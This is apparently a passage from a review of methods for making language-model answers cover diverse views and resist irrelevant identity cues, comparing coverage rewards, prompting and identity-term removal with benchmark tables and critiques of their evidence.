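reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + distinctness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage earns points in steps. An answer that matches three of five reference views gets 1.2 points, and one that matches four gets the full 1.5. If both answers are correctly formatted and the views within each are all distinct, their total scores are 1.7 and 2.

Under these rules, matching the fifth view adds nothing, so a model can leave out the rarest one without losing reward. An answer that lists twenty distinct views also gets the maximum if four of them match, so the reward discourages repetition but not views that nobody holds. Without the distinctness reward, answers kept getting longer during training while coverage barely changed.

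The table compares the trained model with alternatives. The first score is a language model's average estimate of the probability that an answer expresses a reference view. The second comes from a modified version of OvertonBench, the test that groups people by their opinions and scores an answer by how many of those groups it represents.

| System | Match with reference views (%) | Modified OvertonBench |
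|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to analyse the topic | 21.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, combined by Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly changed the small model, but the comparison in the first column is tilted in its favour. The reference views are mostly about values, rights and duties, and the small model was trained on examples from the same collection. The other models were prompted to give "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", so they could write an accurate paragraph on the history of a subject and get no credit for it. On OvertonBench, which none of the models were trained on, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only a prompt.

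The OvertonBench scores aren't comparable with those from the original test. The original measured how well a whole answer represents a person's view, which Fu and colleagues argue favours answers that take one side. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether an answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's opinion. This is a reasonable way to test whether views are included, but it doesn't measure whether people feel represented.

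ChatGPT wrote the reference views that Fu and colleagues call "human", and people then reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may lean towards the values of majority groups. If a minority view is missing from the list, the model gets no coverage reward for including it.

### Asking for more views, or asking the user

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for several perspectives, but results vary widely between models. In Feng and colleagues' tests, such a request raised Llama 3 8B's coverage from 21 to 31 percent but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 17 to 14 percent. The request often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" format. Fu and colleagues found a larger gain for GPT-5.4 over small models, but they didn't test GPT-5.4 without the request, so their result doesn't show how much the request helped.

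Even when a request for more views adds some, it may not add enough of the rare ones, as Majer and colleagues found with book reviews. Users who don't know that something is missing won't ask. A developer can put the request in the assistant's standing instructions instead, but the assistant will then also give longer answers to questions that don't need them.

There is much less evidence that clarifying questions help. None of these experiments tested whether an assistant gives minority users better answers when it asks about their circumstances, though Zhang, Milli and colleagues quote one PRISM rater who complained that the model was "missing asking me questions".

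AmbigQA, a related test, measures whether a model can list the different meanings of an ambiguous question and answer each one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.257 out of 1. This gives only some idea of how well the model notices that a question needs clarifying, because the score also depends on its answers.

### Removing identity terms that don't matter

The AmbigQA result comes from an experiment on the opposite problem, in which a stated identity changes an answer that should stay the same. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I am Muslim" or "I am a senior citizen" before questions and compared results for 18 identities. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. The model's internal signals distinguished true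 answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, so the stated identity seems to affect which answer the model gives rather than the knowledge stored in it.

One method rewrites the question before the model answers it. Software first finds words that describe the user's age, race, religion, gender, education or work. A language model then judges whether removing each term would change the information needed for the answer. If it wouldn't, another model deletes the term or replaces it with a neutral word such as "individual", and the assistant answers the rewritten question. An optional last step adjusts the style for the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

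To measure how unequal the results were, the researchers averaged the distance between each identity's score and the mean score:

gap = average of |score for one identity − mean score for all identities|

The table gives four of their twelve comparisons, in percentage points. The middle column gives the results with a simple instruction not to rely on the user's identity.

| Test and model | No remedy | Instruction to ignore identity | Irrelevant terms removed |
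|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge, gpt-oss-20B | 4.48 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Ambiguous questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Refusing harmful requests, gpt-oss-20B | 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.33 |

Removing the terms reduced the gap in all twelve comparisons, by 77 percent on average, whereas the instruction sometimes widened it. Llama's scores stayed within 0.3 points of its scores on questions that mentioned no identity. In ten of the twelve comparisons, however, the original gap was below one percentage point, so most of the absolute reductions were small.

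The method depends on judging which details are relevant to a question. The researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8 percent, which leaves about six errors. In one, the method deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans were working longer hours.

The high agreement is weak evidence about questions where a user's identity matters, because the researchers mostly added identities to questions that had nothing to do with them. Suppose a user writes, "I'm Black. What does an early Lyme disease rash look like?" The model that checks relevance has to account for the rash looking different on darker skin. If it associates the rash only with a red ring, it may classify the first sentence as irrelevant and delete it. The user would then get the default description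 despite having given the detail that should have changed it. A model is most likely to make this mistake on subjects where its default answer already leaves people out.

The method also works only on identities that users state outright, so it would not catch assumptions based on dialect or earlier conversations. The researchers tested it only on open-weight models, and did not try it on the messages about distress in which other models blamed users' troubles on their identity.

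### Which failure each remedy addresses

The remedies solve different problems, and not all of them change the default. Removing identity terms gives users the default answer whatever their identity. That helps if the default is good, but if it leaves something out, users who would otherwise have received a better answer now get the same omission.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Who judged the improvement |
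|---|---|---|
| Varied candidates for raters | Raters can't choose a view that no candidate contains | GPT-4o |
| Modular Pluralism | An answer omits reasonable views | Language models and five annotators |
| Reward for coverage | An answer omits reasonable views | Mainly language models |
| Removing irrelevant identity terms | A stated identity changes an answer for no good reason | Standard benchmark scoring, with the researchers checking 500 rewrites |
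| Clarifying questions | The assistant lacks a detail about the user | No test |

None of these experiments had people from the affected groups rate the new answers. The 15,000 people in the Community Alignment survey did express their own preferences, but about existing answers rather than those of the retrained models. The five annotators for Modular Pluralism judged which answer seemed more pluralistic, not whether it reflected their own view. Two outside annotators and GPT-4 made the same kind of judgment for the later *VISPA* (2026), a method that selects relevant values and adjusts the model's answer to reflect them. Researchers can ask people about their own views, as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did for summaries of public opinion.

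The tests of coverage also concern values and opinions far more than circumstances, even in medicine. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) proposes a method based on assigning roles to a model, and tests the method on *VITAL* (2025), a collection of health questions from moral dilemmas, surveys and opinion polls. Such questions can show whether an answer includes different views on, say, ending treatment, but not whether a description of a symptom fits patients with different bodies. So there is no direct evidence that any of these remedies would add darker skin to the answer about the rash.
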